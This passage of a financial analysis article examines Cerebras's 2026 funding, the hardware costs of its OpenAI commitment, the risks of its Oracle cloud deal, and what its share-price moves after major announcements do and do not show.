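The Oracle deal may also diversify Cerebras less than it seems to. Oracle has built some of its largest data centers for OpenAI, so both companies would suffer if OpenAI spent less.

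Cerebras's funding in 2026 has included $6.4 billion from its listing, $1 billion from a private funding round, a $1 billion loan from OpenAI and an $850 million credit line, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss*. Even so, Feldman told analysts in November that the company was considering ways to finance further growth.

By a rough calculation, Cerebras would need about 28,000 CS-3s for OpenAI's 750 megawatts. Xie and colleagues estimated that each contains $450,000 in parts, so the parts would cost about $12.5 billion. CS-4s draw more power per wafer, so the same electricity would run only about 17,000 wafers, which would cost roughly $8 billion if each wafer costs the same to build. Cerebras doesn't need all the money at once, because revenue from the early machines can help pay for later ones. But it has also committed to billions of dollars in rent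 and has other customers to supply.

Selling the computers to Oracle would ease the strain on Cerebras's finances, but if Cerebras received a share of the fees instead, it would have to finance Oracle's service as well.

Cerebras is unlikely to run out of money before the Oracle service opens. Its core operating loss of $32 million a quarter is tiny compared with the $8.4 billion in cash it raised this year, although that loss doesn't include all its spending on machines and buildings. If money ran short, the first effect Oracle's customers noticed would probably be slower deliveries.

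### What the share price can show

Cerebras's shares rose about 9.5% on 27 October, the day of the Oracle announcement, a rise that was not large by the stock's standards.

| Date in 2026 | News | Share price move |
|---|---|---|
| June | First results as a listed company, with a warning about cloud margins | Down 10% |
| August | Second-quarter results | Down nearly 20% |
| 27 October | Oracle service | Up about 9.5% |
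| 12 November | Third-quarter results and Microsoft deal | Up 17% to 18% in late trading |
| 1 December | Nvidia partnership | Up more than 19% |

A one-day move in the share price reflects how much investors changed their minds that day, and many things besides the news can affect that. The whole market may have risen, or investors may already have expected part of the announcement. On 27 October, they may also have seen Oracle's decision as a sign that other cloud companies would follow, as Microsoft did within three weeks.

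The size of the October rise suggests that investors were probably raising their estimate of Cerebras's chances with cloud companies in general, not just responding to a single order. InTickers gives Cerebras a market value of $26.4 billion in mid-November. If it was worth about the same in October, a 9.5% rise added more than $2 billion. Even at Komin's target gross margin of 60%, Cerebras would need to sell well over $3 billion of machines to earn that much gross profit, before paying its engineers. An order that large is possible, but nothing in the revenue targets suggests one.

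Cerebras's shares moved in opposite directions after similar results in August and November, so these moves are weak evidence of the company's health. Both times, Cerebras raised its forecast for the year, beat its own guidance for core revenue and reported a GAAP loss that looked far worse than analysts' forecasts. The shares fell nearly 20% in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*, and jumped in November. The Microsoft deal and the strong fourth-quarter forecast can explain some of the difference.

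Cerebras's share price gains don't always last. The shares were at $108.72 just after the November results, according to InTickers. By 30 November they were about 46% below the offering price of $185, or about $100, a fall of some 8% in two weeks. They then rose to roughly $119 on the Nvidia news.

A low share price makes raising money more expensive. To raise $1 billion, Cerebras would have to sell 10 million new shares at $100 each, compared with 5.4 million at the offering price.

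Investors seem to expect strong growth from Cerebras, though some worry that wafer-sized chips will remain a niche product. Kansal (2026), in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*, noted in June that the shares had fallen 31% from their peak after the listing and that doubts remained about whether the design would stay efficient as AI models grew. Those doubts have a sound technical basis, since larger models need more wafers. But the article also reported that analysts expected strong growth. Even in mid-November, when its shares were 41% below the offering price, Cerebras was worth about nine times the revenue it hopes to earn in 2027, which is more than investors would pay for a company they expected to stay small.

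Most of that growth is supposed to come from OpenAI, so the share price depends largely on whether investors expect OpenAI to take and pay for what it ordered. By 5 December, worries about OpenAI's spending had overshadowed the lift from the Nvidia partnership, according to *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026). The shares could therefore rise or fall a long way without any change in the prospects for Oracle's service.
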